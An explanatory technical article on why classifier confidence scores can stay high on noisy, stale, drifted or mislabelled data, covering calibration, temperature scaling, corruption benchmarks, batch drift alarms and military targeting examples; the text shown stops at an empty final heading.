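# Why classifiers can be confident about bad data, and how to show users the difference

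## What a confidence score measures and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", a patient's record "sepsis" or "no sepsis", or a set of sensor readings with the name of a gas. It usually also outputs a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that most people read as the chance that the answer is right. That reading is often fair, but it depends on input data quality, meaning how accurately the data describe the current state of the thing being classified. The score does not include a separate measure of that quality. A classifier can output 0.98 from a record that is seven years old or from a camera pointing into the sun.

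For 36 months, the University of California San Diego ran a test rig in which 16 slowly ageing gas sensors measured one of six gases at a time, in 13,910 runs. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) trained seven common classifiers on data from the first ten months and tested them on the remaining 26. The accuracy of all seven fell steeply as the months went by. In a hypothetical reading from month 30, one of these classifiers outputs "gas 4, 0.98". It computes this from 128 numbers, eight per sensor, none of which is the sensors' age. The 0.98 expresses how far gas 4 came out ahead of the other five gases on those numbers. An operator would need another way to check whether the sensors still respond as they did in month 5.

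### From raw scores to a percentage

A neural network that classifies first computes one raw score per class (the field's word is "logit"). The class with the highest raw score wins. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The confidence score is the winner's share. With only two classes the formula shrinks to

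$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin, the winner's raw score minus the runner-up's. A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. Double the margin to 4 and the confidence rises to 0.98.

The formula gives the same score whatever made the margin double. The cause might be a sharper picture or a patch of glare that resembles one of the classes. Training can also widen the margin without any change in the picture. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the penalty by raising the network's confidence in them, so the margins keep growing after the evidence has stopped improving.

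Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the top class the same 0.88 as scores of −7 and −9, because only the difference between them matters. And since the shares must add up to 1 over the listed classes, none can go to "the lens is dirty" unless that is one of the classes.

Other kinds of classifier calculate confidence differently. In the gas experiment, a decision tree classified each reading through a series of yes-or-no tests. Its confidence was the fraction of training examples with the same test answers that belonged to the winning class. This fraction is easier to interpret than a softmax share, but it still describes a new reading only by its resemblance to training examples.

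Confidence scores are still useful on clean images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how well softmax confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on such images. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5. Over 48 runs on four sets of images, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.876, better than a more elaborate score that needed seven passes through the network. But when noise was added to the images, the average confidence of another group of networks exceeded their accuracy by 0.38.

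### Far from the training data

One might expect a classifier's confidence to fade as inputs become less like anything in its training data. For a large family of networks the opposite happens in the extreme. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that for almost any input $x$, multiplying it by a larger and larger factor $\alpha$ drives the confidence to certainty:

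$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \, p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

In the proof, such a network's units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. An input moving outward along a ray eventually stays in one region, where each raw score changes at a constant rate. The rates differ between classes, so the top class's margin keeps growing and confidence rises with it. In the two-class formula, margins of 2, 4 and 8 give confidences of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. The argument fails if two classes have exactly the same rates in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

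They also tested this by multiplying random noise by larger and larger factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

Pixel values have a maximum, so real images never travel far along the ray and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The size of the effect on valid images has to be measured. When Hein and colleagues forced the scaled noise back into the legal range of pixel values, at least 98.7% of the noise images still received more than 95% confidence. The effect was milder on unscaled inputs. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 0.95 on its own test photographs and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. That is still far above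 the 0.10 that an even split across its ten classes would give. Measurements from a gas sensor or a pressure gauge need not have as strict a maximum as pixels, so the theorem may matter more there.

Softmax alone does not cause the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues proved that an older design that also uses softmax, the radial basis function network, gives every class nearly equal confidence far from the training examples, because its raw scores are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on those examples. They also trained a ReLU network to give every class equal confidence on noise, and its test error on ordinary pictures hardly changed. However, scaling up the noise enough still made the retrained CIFAR-10 network overconfident, at a median factor of about 45. The overconfidence theorem covers only networks with ReLU units or a close variant.

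### Calibration

Whether a score of 0.95 deserves to be read as "95% likely to be right" is a question about calibration. A classifier is calibrated over a stated set of inputs if its confidence scores agree with the share of answers that prove right. Out of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the score,

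$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

No one can check this for every possible $p$ with a finite number of examples, so the usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sort the answers into groups with similar scores (Guo and colleagues used 15). In each group $B_m$ compare the share of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}$, with the average score, $\mathrm{conf}$. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the $n$ answers:

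$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that the accurate, very deep networks of 2017 did poorly on this measure. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an error of 16.5% by this measure, mostly from overconfidence, while a much smaller network with a 1990s design had an error of 4.9%. Classifiers can also be underconfident. Kalita and Singh describe one, stopped after only 50 training steps, that was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of about 26%.

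As a remedy, Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, the temperature $T$, before softmax. With $T = 2$, a margin of 4 becomes 2, and a confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.88. Engineers choose $T$ by minimising a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes, using labelled examples that the network did not train on. The order of the classes never changes, so the answers stay the same. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) report in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is now the most popular calibration method and that scikit-learn, a standard software library, includes it. They prove that it is the only adjustment linear in the raw scores that leaves every predicted class unchanged. They also warn that if the sample used to choose $T$ is small, the network may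 make no mistakes on it, in which case the best temperature is zero and every confidence score goes to 1.

Temperature scaling cannot adjust to the condition of a particular input, because it applies the same $T$ to a sharp image and to a smeared one. It also does not help in the setting of Hein and colleagues, where the margin grows without limit and still does so after division by $T$. Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the training, adjustment and test examples all come from the same distribution, that is, the same mixture of situations.

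That assumption failed for the gas rig as it aged. All seven classifiers that Jourdan and colleagues trained were well calibrated on held-back runs from months 1 to 10, but their calibration was much worse on months 11 to 36. It worsened least for random forests, which average many decision trees. The results also varied more from one training run to the next. Jourdan and colleagues conclude that good calibration on early data usually does not reveal how well a model will be calibrated after drift.

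### When fog arrives

A small invented example shows how a perfectly calibrated score can mislead. A roadside camera feeds a classifier that, for simplicity, always outputs a confidence of 0.95. On clean images it is right 98% of the time and on blurred images 68%. During testing, 90% of the images are clean. The overall share of right answers is

$$0.90 \times 0.98 + 0.10 \times 0.68 = 0.95$$

The score of 0.95 is 3 points too low for the clean images and 27 points too high for the blurred ones. The calibration error is still zero because there are nine times as many clean images, so the two errors cancel.

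When fog blurs every image, the classifier still outputs 0.95, but only 68% of those predictions are correct. In general, if a fraction $b$ of the images is blurred, the proportion correct is $0.98 - 0.30b$, or 83% when half are blurred. Refitting the temperature during the fog would make the scores far too low on the next clear morning. To interpret a score, users also need to know $b$ or, better, whether the particular image is blurred.

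A threshold is a cut-off that turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no result, such as "act if the confidence is at least 0.90". In the example, every image passes that threshold, whether it was taken in fog or sunshine, and a person who receives only the "yes" does not even see the score.

### Four faults in the data

Besides being blurry, inputs can be noisy, obstructed or out of date. Values can be missing, and the labels used for training can be wrong. A quality monitor, which judges the input separately from the classifier's answer, can detect a fault only if the fault changes the input in a way the monitor can measure.

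Noise and obstruction usually affect images in similar ways whatever the scene. Fog lowers contrast, for example, and a shaking camera smears edges. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used this regularity in an object detector, a program that finds and names the things in a picture. They added a small network and trained it to place images with the same kind of damage close together, regardless of content. The damage score for a new image is its distance from the average position of clean images. At the heaviest of five levels of artificial damage, this score distinguished damaged from clean images with an AUROC of 97.1 out of 100, compared with 77.7 for the best score based on a detector's confidence in its own output. At the lightest level, the figures were 88.6 and 52.9, the latter barely better than guessing. Confidence does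 worse partly because a detector may find no objects in thick fog, and then it produces no low confidence scores that would indicate a problem.

The damage score worked less well on real weather than on artificial damage. On one collection of driving images it reached between 69 and 87, depending on the weather and on whether training had included simulated weather. A high damage score does not necessarily mean a wrong answer, since some degraded pictures are still easy to read. Slow sensor drift is harder to handle than fog because a drifted reading may look like a normal reading of another gas. Finding the fault then requires comparison with earlier readings or a second instrument.

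Stale data were right when recorded but may no longer be. A directory entry for a pharmacy that closed last year can have a valid address, plausible opening hours and no empty fields. A monitor that checks for damage will find none, because the entry is an accurate copy of what someone once wrote down. The entry's age matters, but systems often don't pass it to the model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of problem as one of omitted variables, where something outside the input influences the true answer and the model can only output an average over its possible values. The paper shows that such a model can overstate uncertainty for some cases while understating it for others. Record age fits that description well, since a model that doesn't see it can overstate uncertainty for fresh entries and understate it for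 old ones.

Wrong labels lie outside the input altogether. A photograph can be flawless while the training set lists it under the wrong name. Gruber and colleagues work out what this does to a two-class model. Suppose that for some input the true probability of class 1 is 0.98, and that annotators flip one label in ten at random. Among the recorded labels, class 1 then appears with probability

$$0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.884$$

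and a model that learns perfectly from those labels will output about 0.88. More examples with the same error rate do not repair this. Purely random flips pull every probability towards one half, and they do no harm only where the truth was already fifty-fifty. Label errors in the test data add a separate problem, because they distort the accuracy against which everyone measures calibration.

Missing values are the easiest fault to see because they leave empty fields, but they are also the easiest to erase. Many models cannot run with empty fields, so engineers fill them with estimates. Unless the engineers also mark which values are estimates, the classifier cannot distinguish them from measurements. Much standard software instead drops every incomplete record during training. Gruber and colleagues show that the model then learns the patterns in the complete records, which differ from those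 in the whole population whenever completeness is related to the answer among otherwise similar cases. For example, if the sickest patients are the ones who miss their blood tests, the patients with complete records will be healthier on average than the ward as a whole. Records that are missing entirely are harder to notice because they leave no empty fields.

### Why the usual two kinds of uncertainty do not settle it

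Textbooks divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, and the standard example is the roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and, on the common definition, disappears with enough data. Methods exist for estimating each kind, but bad data doesn't fit neatly into either.

The trouble is that the boundary moves with what one has measured. Gruber and colleagues use the die itself: with no measurements the roll is pure chance, and with its position and every rotation known it would be predictable. The pharmacy directory gives the same result in numbers. Say that half the entries with a certain set of fields are recent and 98% of those are still right, while the other half are old and 60% of those are. A model without dates outputs 0.79 for all of them. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is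 $p(1-p)$, here 0.166, and it splits into two parts:

$$0.166 = 0.130 + 0.036$$

The 0.130 is the average variance within the recent entries and within the old ones, and the 0.036 comes from mixing the two groups. Without the dates, all of this variance looks random, but the 0.036 reflects missing information that the dates would supply. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly points out that a model that tracks more variables can sometimes explain what a simpler model treats as irreducible noise.

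Even the definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty for language-model agents, considers a case in which only two candidate models remain, each completely certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it depends on how many candidates remain. Engineers who have to act on the result sometimes sort uncertainty instead by whether it comes from the model, the input, or use outside the intended conditions.

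Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the two-way division leaves something out. The proof uses an example with two places, A and B, and a hidden coin that has already landed. At A, every label is a fresh coin toss unrelated to the hidden coin. At B, the label is whatever the hidden coin shows. All the training data come from A, but the task is to predict the label at B. A million more examples from A leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, the same as with no data, while a single observation at B removes it. The uncertainty is therefore a lack of knowledge, but more data from A can't reduce it. Young also shows that disagreement among separately trained networks, a popular warning sign, can shrink to zero while this kind of uncertainty remains.

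More training data may not help a classifier recognize stale records. If every entry in the training set was fresh when someone labelled it, the model can't learn from ten million more fresh entries how an entry's accuracy changes over a few years, even if the date is one of the fields. For a single pharmacy's entry, a phone call to the pharmacy can settle whether it is still correct.

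## Image classifiers tested on deliberately corrupted pictures

Photographs taken in fog rarely come with matching ones taken in clear air, so it is hard to tell how much the fog changed a classifier's answer. Researchers therefore use software to corrupt clean, labelled pictures. They know the right answer and the amount of corruption, so they can attribute any change in accuracy or confidence to the corruption.

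### The corruption benchmarks

The standard collections come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019). They started from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (typical of low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
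- blur: poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and zooming
- weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every picture. Where possible, the damage also varies within a level, so every picture gets its own fog cloud, for example. CIFAR-10-C is a matching set for the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

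The networks are supposed to be trained on clean pictures, with the corruptions used only in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions, partly because earlier experiments had shown that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an older and weaker one. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

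$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%). On corrupted pictures it averaged 77% as many, ranging from 57% for changed brightness to 89% for frosted glass. Another network, VGG-11, made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures but more on pixelated ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's error on clean pictures from its error on corrupted ones and found almost no progress in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet, since corruption lowered the newer networks' accuracy by about as much as it lowered AlexNet's.

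### Confidence on corrupted pictures

Corruption error counts only wrong answers. It doesn't measure whether confidence falls along with accuracy, which would give users at least some warning. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this for seven ways of producing a confidence score in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, and tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set, made by applying 16 types of corruption at five levels.

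The simplest method was the plain softmax score. Temperature scaling adjusted that score using a temperature fitted on clean pictures. Dropout ran the same picture through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and averaged the results. An ensemble averaged the outputs of ten separately trained networks. Of the remaining three methods, one learned a range of values for each of the network's weights instead of a single value, one did this only in the last layer, and one used dropout only in the last layer.

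For every method, accuracy fell and calibration error rose as the corruption became more severe. The table gives the calibration error of four methods in percentage points. For each dataset, the first figure is the median over all the corrupted versions, and the second is the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded. The last column is for a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the task was to predict clicks.

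| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on both sets of pictures, though it helped much less on the badly affected versions than on the typical ones. It worked well on clean and lightly damaged pictures. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median error by more than half, but a quarter of the corrupted versions still had an error above 18 points.

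An invented two-class example shows why. Suppose a network's typical margin, the gap between its two raw scores, is 4 on clean pictures. Its confidence is then 0.98, but only 88% of its answers are right. A temperature of 2 halves the margin and lowers the confidence to 0.88, which matches the accuracy. When noise is added to the pictures, the margin shrinks only to 3, while accuracy drops to 62%. Without scaling, the confidence would be 0.95. With the temperature of 2 it is 0.82, which is better but still 20 points too high. A temperature of 6 would give the right 0.62 on the noisy pictures, but it would also lower the confidence on clean ones to 0.66. The right temperature depends on the damage, so it can't be chosen from clean pictures alone.

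For the advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues replaced entries in the category fields with random ones, to roughly imitate how such categories appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling made calibration on this data worse than leaving the scores alone. This may be because the network was slightly underconfident on its clean validation data. The fitted temperature would then have been below 1, raising all the scores.

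Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, did best overall. Networks that start from different random weights tend to make similar predictions on clean pictures and different ones on damaged pictures. If one gives "cat" 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, the average is 0.50, so the score falls without anyone having to specify the kind of damage. Extra size does not seem to explain the benefit, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on moderately or heavily damaged pictures. Five networks gave most of the gain of ten, but still needed five times the computation of one.

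The ranking of methods varied between tests. Learning ranges for all the weights worked best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, despite the lowest accuracy on clean ones, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet. Ensembles were no better calibrated than plain softmax on the advertisements. In a test on bacterial DNA that included sequences from classes absent from the training data, even the best method got fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 right.

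The networks in these tests are now outdated. More recent work has examined whether clean data can be used to predict which networks will cope with corruption. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of three convolutional networks (the type that scans a picture with small filters). Using only the original CIFAR-10 data, they computed measures, including calibration error, that might predict how much accuracy each version would lose on corrupted pictures. Measures that worked for clean test pictures did not reliably work for corrupted ones, and no family of measures was dependable across all the settings. They did not test vision-language models, the larger systems that handle pictures and text together, so their findings may not apply to those.

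Confidence can still be useful on damaged input. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) studied programs that recognise hand actions in video from simpler relations, such as a hand touching a cup. Each relation has a confidence score. Severe damage reduced accuracy from 0.89 to 0.58. Under moderate damage, accuracy was 0.74 when the programs gave uncertain relations less weight and 0.64 when they did not use the confidence scores.

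### Repeating the classification after a small change

Another approach is to alter the picture slightly and see whether the answer stays the same. If it changes, it seems fragile. Kalita and Singh tested how much this check adds to the ordinary confidence score. They applied six mild changes to each picture: a rotation of 2°, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score gives equal weight to the share of the six versions that keep the original label and the steadiness of the confidence across them. Computing this score made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

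On clean pictures the extra work bought nothing. In the 48 runs where plain confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.876, the consistency score reached only 0.819. Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. A small change to the picture moves the raw scores by some amount $\Delta$, a list with one entry per class. For the label to flip, that movement has to close the margin $m$ between the top two classes, which is possible only if

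$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The original output already contains $m$, so consistency can add information only if the raw scores move further for wrong answers than for right answers with the same margin. Among clean pictures with similar margins, the size of this movement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.515, where guessing would give 0.5.

Noise changes this, because it can inflate the margin. Under the four types of noise in CIFAR-10-C, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. The light blur was the most useful of the six changes. Used alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the classifier's answer changes afterwards, the noise probably produced the original answer. On pictures that were already blurry, the consistency score did slightly worse than the margin.

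The benefit also depended on whether the training examples included similar corruption. Kalita and Singh trained a small model to combine consistency with confidence. Training it on labelled examples of the same noise improved the AUROC under noise by 0.13. The gain was 0.067 with examples of other types of noise, 0.009 with only clean examples, and 0.002 with examples of every family of corruption except noise. An engineer who knows what sort of noise to expect could use the method, but it gives little protection against unanticipated faults.

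The method did better against deliberate attacks, in which someone alters the pixels slightly to produce a confident wrong answer. For the weakest attack tested, the consistency score separated clean from attacked pictures with an AUROC of 0.83. Plain confidence scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack raises confidence. Attackers who knew about the consistency score could evade it, but few of the attacks that did so still changed the answer.

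An answer can also be stable and wrong. Kalita and Singh trained networks on retinal scans in which only 8% of the examples showed drusen, deposits under the retina. One network recognised 12% of the drusen scans in a test set with equal numbers of each class. Its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers, because the fault came from the mix of training examples and small changes to the scans did not reveal it.

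### Looking at many scores together

Confidence scores are more informative when pooled across many pictures. Kalita and Singh estimated the accuracy of networks on whole sets of corrupted pictures without labels for them. Their method uses clean, labelled pictures to find a cut-off where the share of confidence scores above it equals the share of right answers. It then estimates accuracy on the new set as the share of scores above that cut-off. The estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 points for simply averaging the confidence scores.

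In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert describe an alarm that works on the same principle. It tests whether the scores from a recent batch of pictures have the same distribution as when the system was known to be working properly, but it does not estimate accuracy.

When engineers install the system, they collect confidence scores under normal conditions, 50,000 of them in the experiments. Later, the test converts every new score into a rank, the share of those reference scores that lie below it. As long as nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them are below 0.05 and about half are below 0.5. For a batch of $m$ pictures, the test finds the largest gap between the observed share and the expected one:

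$$D = \max_{0 \le r \le 1} \bigl| \text{share of ranks up to } r - r \bigr|$$

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, from which the method takes its name. The alarm goes off if $D$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the batch size and on the rate of false alarms $\alpha$ that the users accept, approximately

$$\theta_\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

If the alarm is set to go off falsely in 1% of batches, the threshold for the gap is about 0.16 for a batch of 100 pictures and 0.05 for a batch of 1,000. If 12% of the scores in a batch of 1,000 fall in the range that used to hold the lowest 5%, the gap is at least 0.07 and the alarm goes off. The same gap in a batch of 100 could easily be due to chance.

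A single picture gives the test almost no information. At the same rate of false alarms, the test flags the picture only if its score is in the lowest or highest half per cent of the reference scores. A foggy picture with middling confidence passes, because plenty of clear but difficult pictures have the same confidence.

No test based only on a picture's confidence score can avoid this problem. Sun and Lampert cite a theorem that the share of abnormal pictures such a test catches can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between normal and abnormal scores. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For photographs of ten kinds of animal that the networks had not been trained to recognise, it was between 0.09 and 0.19 for the five networks they tried. With 1% false alarms, a test on single scores could therefore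 catch at most 20% of these photographs. The limit applies to the confidence score, so a monitor that measures the picture's sharpness can do better.

KS(conf) detected all ten kinds of animal with all five networks when given batches of 1,000 pictures. A simpler alarm that reacts to low average confidence missed four of the kinds completely. One of them was the bobcat, on which the networks were more confident overall than on normal pictures. KS(conf) also detected a frozen camera from batches of about 30 pictures. A single picture can't reveal this fault because the camera sends the same picture over and over.

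The number of pictures the test needs depends on both the network and the damage. Sun and Lampert reported that the smallest batch size at which the test never missed a mild blur was 30 for two of the networks and 300 for NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five on clean pictures. For moderate noise, it ranged from 300 to 10,000, and NASNetAlarge again required the most. That network's scores changed least under most kinds of damage, but its answers did not necessarily stay right. It labelled all pictures made up entirely of random black and white dots "window screen", with very high confidence.

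More damage did not always make corrupted pictures easier to detect. ResNet-50's confidence fell as the blur increased, but some of its scores rose again under the heaviest blur.

In operation, the alarm can't go off until a batch is full. A camera that takes one picture a minute needs five hours to fill a batch of 300, and by then the classifier has already given 300 answers. The alarm also doesn't show which answers are wrong or whether the change matters, and with large enough batches, harmless differences will trigger it too. Its statistics assume that the pictures are independent, which consecutive video frames are not.

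### Two military systems

A US Air Force experiment is often cited as an extreme case of misplaced confidence. The original account, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (published by the military news site Defense One in December 2021), reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target-recognition program. At first the program worked with images of one surface-to-surface missile, taken at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked from almost directly above. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its confidence was 90%.

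Taken literally, this is a gap of 65 points. For comparison, a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets had gaps above 28.8 points with plain softmax. But the figures come from a spoken summary, and Defense One did not report the number of images or classes, or how the program calculated its confidence. "Confident 90% of the time" might mean that the average confidence score was 90%, or that 90% of answers scored above some threshold.

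Nothing in the account suggests that the second sensor's data were blurred or noisy. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all differed, and any of these differences could have caused the errors. This was a failure of scope compliance, meaning that the model was used outside the conditions for which it was trained and tested. A monitor that checked only for blur and noise might have passed every image. A batch test on the scores would have helped only if their distribution had changed, and an average confidence of 90% may well have been normal for this program.

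Press reports give accuracy figures in bad weather for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in satellite and drone images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in the summer of 2020 in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank on satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice before a message went to a rocket launcher. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) summarises figures from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. According to other press accounts of the Bloomberg report, the figures refer to recognising tanks, and the fall to 30% happened in snow.

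These numbers are nearly three years old, and Maven may have improved since. They also measure only accuracy. Without Maven's confidence scores for the same images, we cannot tell whether its users would have seen the scores drop in the snow.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration can make the scores match the accuracy in new conditions if someone has labelled examples from those conditions. If the Air Force had labelled some of the second sensor's images and used them to refit the scores, the program's confidence might have dropped from 90% to about 25%. Users would then have known not to rely on it. The program would still have been wrong three times out of four, because temperature scaling never changes which class scores highest. With only two classes, its confidence could not have dropped to 25%, because the top score is always at least 0.5.

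Temperature scaling also does little to separate correct answers from wrong ones under the same conditions. In Kalita and Singh's 48 runs on clean pictures, it left the AUROC of plain confidence unchanged. On noisy pictures, where the margin's AUROC was only 0.753, a better temperature would correct the average confidence but leave most of the confident mistakes among the confident answers.

Conditions also change from one picture to the next, and no single temperature suits both snow and a clear sky. Engineers could fit a separate temperature for each kind and level of damage they expect, but the system would then have to measure the damage in each picture to choose the right one. That measurement would have to come from the picture or the camera, because the confidence score does not provide it.

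## Wrong labels in training and test data

Recalibration works only if its examples have the right labels. Random label errors tend to lower a classifier's confidence. But if people or instruments keep making the same mistake on one kind of input, the classifier learns the mistake, and its wrong answers count as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

### A fault that technicians log as normal

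Suppose a factory trains a classifier on sensor readings that its technicians have labelled "normal" or "fault". One kind of fault, a slow valve leak, is hard to hear, and the technicians labelled 90% of these leaks "normal". The leaks still leave a recognisable pattern in the readings. Since 90% of the readings with that pattern are labelled "normal", a classifier that fits the data well outputs "normal" for them with a confidence of 0.90.

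The same technicians labelled the test set, and they marked 90 of its 100 leaks "normal". The classifier predicts "normal" for all 100 with 90% confidence. Measured against these labels, its accuracy on leaks is 90% and its calibration error is zero, even though every one of those predictions is wrong.

This is also hard to see in the overall figures. If the test set has 10,000 readings and the classifier gets everything except the leaks right, its accuracy is 99.9% by the recorded labels but 99.0% by the correct ones. More data from the same technicians would only bring the score for leaks closer to 0.90.

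*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) explains that a flexible model trained with the usual loss functions does best by outputting the probability of each recorded label. This equals the probability of the true class only if the labels are right.

### Random errors

Random flips pull every probability towards an even split, as Gruber and colleagues showed for two classes. Olmin and Lindsten give the formula for $K$ classes. If annotators replace a fraction $\omega$ of the labels with one of the other $K-1$ classes, chosen at random, and the true probability of class $k$ is $g_k$, its probability among the recorded labels is

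$$\tilde{g}_k = \left(1 - \frac{\omega K}{K-1}\right) g_k + \frac{\omega}{K-1}$$

The formula is the same for every class, so the order of the classes doesn't change. With ten classes and 20% errors, a true probability of 1 becomes 0.80. In a small experiment with two classes and 20% of the training labels flipped, a network still got 98.4% of clean test examples right, compared with 99.2% for one trained on clean labels, but it was clearly less certain. Olmin and Lindsten prove that a model that learns noisy labels perfectly is not calibrated to the true ones.

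A well-fitted classifier still ranks the right class first only if the right label remains the most common one for every input, which with two classes means an error rate below one half. Suppose a recognisable kind of input always belongs to one class, and annotators label a share $e$ of it as the other. The classifier gives the right answer with confidence $1-e$ if $e$ is below one half, and the wrong answer with confidence $e$ if it is above. At 20% errors, it is always right, with a confidence of 0.80. At 90%, the rate for the leaks, it is always wrong, with a confidence of 0.90.

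*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports the effect of corrupting the labels of a model that picks one of several options. In the last row of the table, the errors swapped options that are easy to confuse.

| Errors added | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | −12.3 | 13.1% |
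| 40%, random | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20%, similar options | −7.2 | 8.9% |

The model was underconfident in all four runs with corrupted labels. Swapping similar options is a systematic mistake, but with 20% of labels swapped, most were still right. With 10% random errors, the calibration error was slightly lower than with clean labels, although the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident. The researchers did only one run for each kind of corruption and also fitted the temperature on corrupted labels, so the wrong training labels may not explain the whole effect.

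A large network that trains for too long can also memorise individual wrong labels, so random errors don't always lower its confidence. Some training penalties are designed to ignore random errors. Olmin and Lindsten show that these keep the answers accurate in theory but do not guarantee calibration, and that networks trained with them can still memorise errors.

### Wrong labels in the test set

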